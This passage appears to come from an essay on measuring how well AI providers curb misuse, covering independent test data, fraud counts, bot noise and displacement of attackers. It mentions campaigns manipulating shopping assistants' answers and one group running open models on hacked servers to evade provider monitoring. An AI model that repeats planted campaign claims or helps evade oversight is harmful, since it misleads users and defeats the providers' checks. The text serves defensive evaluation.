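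The test cases must also come from a source that the detector's makers don't use. Clayton and colleagues describe a study of browser toolbars that warned people about fake bank websites. Between October and December 2008, two of the toolbars suddenly became much better at recognising the researchers' examples. The researchers concluded that both had acquired new data sources similar to the one the study used. The higher scores therefore didn't show how well the toolbars protected people from other fake sites.

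Providers' published reports are a poor substitute for a count. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than as typical misuse. Twice as many cases in the next report could mean more misuse, better detection or just a longer report.

The absence of attacks can be equally hard to interpret. Kirk recommends passkeys, which are logins tied to a person's device, because they are hard to produce in bulk. Okta, which sells login products, has not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. Passkeys may well stop this fraud, but fraudsters would also have no reason to use them while most sites accept a password. A provider could learn more by requiring passkeys from a random half of new customers who ask for free credit, then comparing how many in each half turn out to be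 resellers.

Even a careful count of requests may include many that harm nobody. Bots accounted for about 30% of the sessions that Vu and colleagues recorded at the seized booters' addresses. Long after one seizure, software was still sending the defunct booter hundreds of orders a day for attacks that never happened. For GEO, a provider can avoid this problem by asking its assistant the same shopping questions each week and counting the answers that repeat a campaign's claims. It should withhold some of the questions from the staff who adjust the assistant, because they may otherwise fix little beyond those answers.

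### Watching for displacement

Buyers often know of other suppliers. Vu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the IP addresses that visited one seized booter also visited another.

A provider can't tell from its own records what happens after sellers or buyers leave. Techzine reports that one group linked to China runs open models on hacked servers to avoid monitoring. If more attackers did this, a provider would see fewer malicious requests and might conclude that its controls had worked, even if the targets of the attacks saw no improvement.

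After acting against one group of sellers, a defender should therefore keep buying from or observing sellers that it left alone, including some that use other assistants, payment methods or open models. If activity there rises soon afterwards, some of it has probably moved from the targeted sellers. Some of the increase may also be growth that would have happened anyway, and the defender again needs the baseline to estimate how much. It can then correct the formula for the profit that moved. If 60% of the profit removed by account controls reappears elsewhere, the return in the invented example falls from 10.8 to 4.3 per dollar.

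No single provider can see all of this, so rival companies would have to share at least some of their counts. They may not want to, since the results could embarrass the company whose assistant is easiest to manipulate. But embarrassment can also push a company to improve. When researchers showed the main Dutch internet providers how their rates of infected customers compared, two had much higher rates than the rest. Employees at both used the figures to persuade their managers to spend more on the problem, and within a few months, according to Clayton and colleagues, both companies were doing at least as well as the others.
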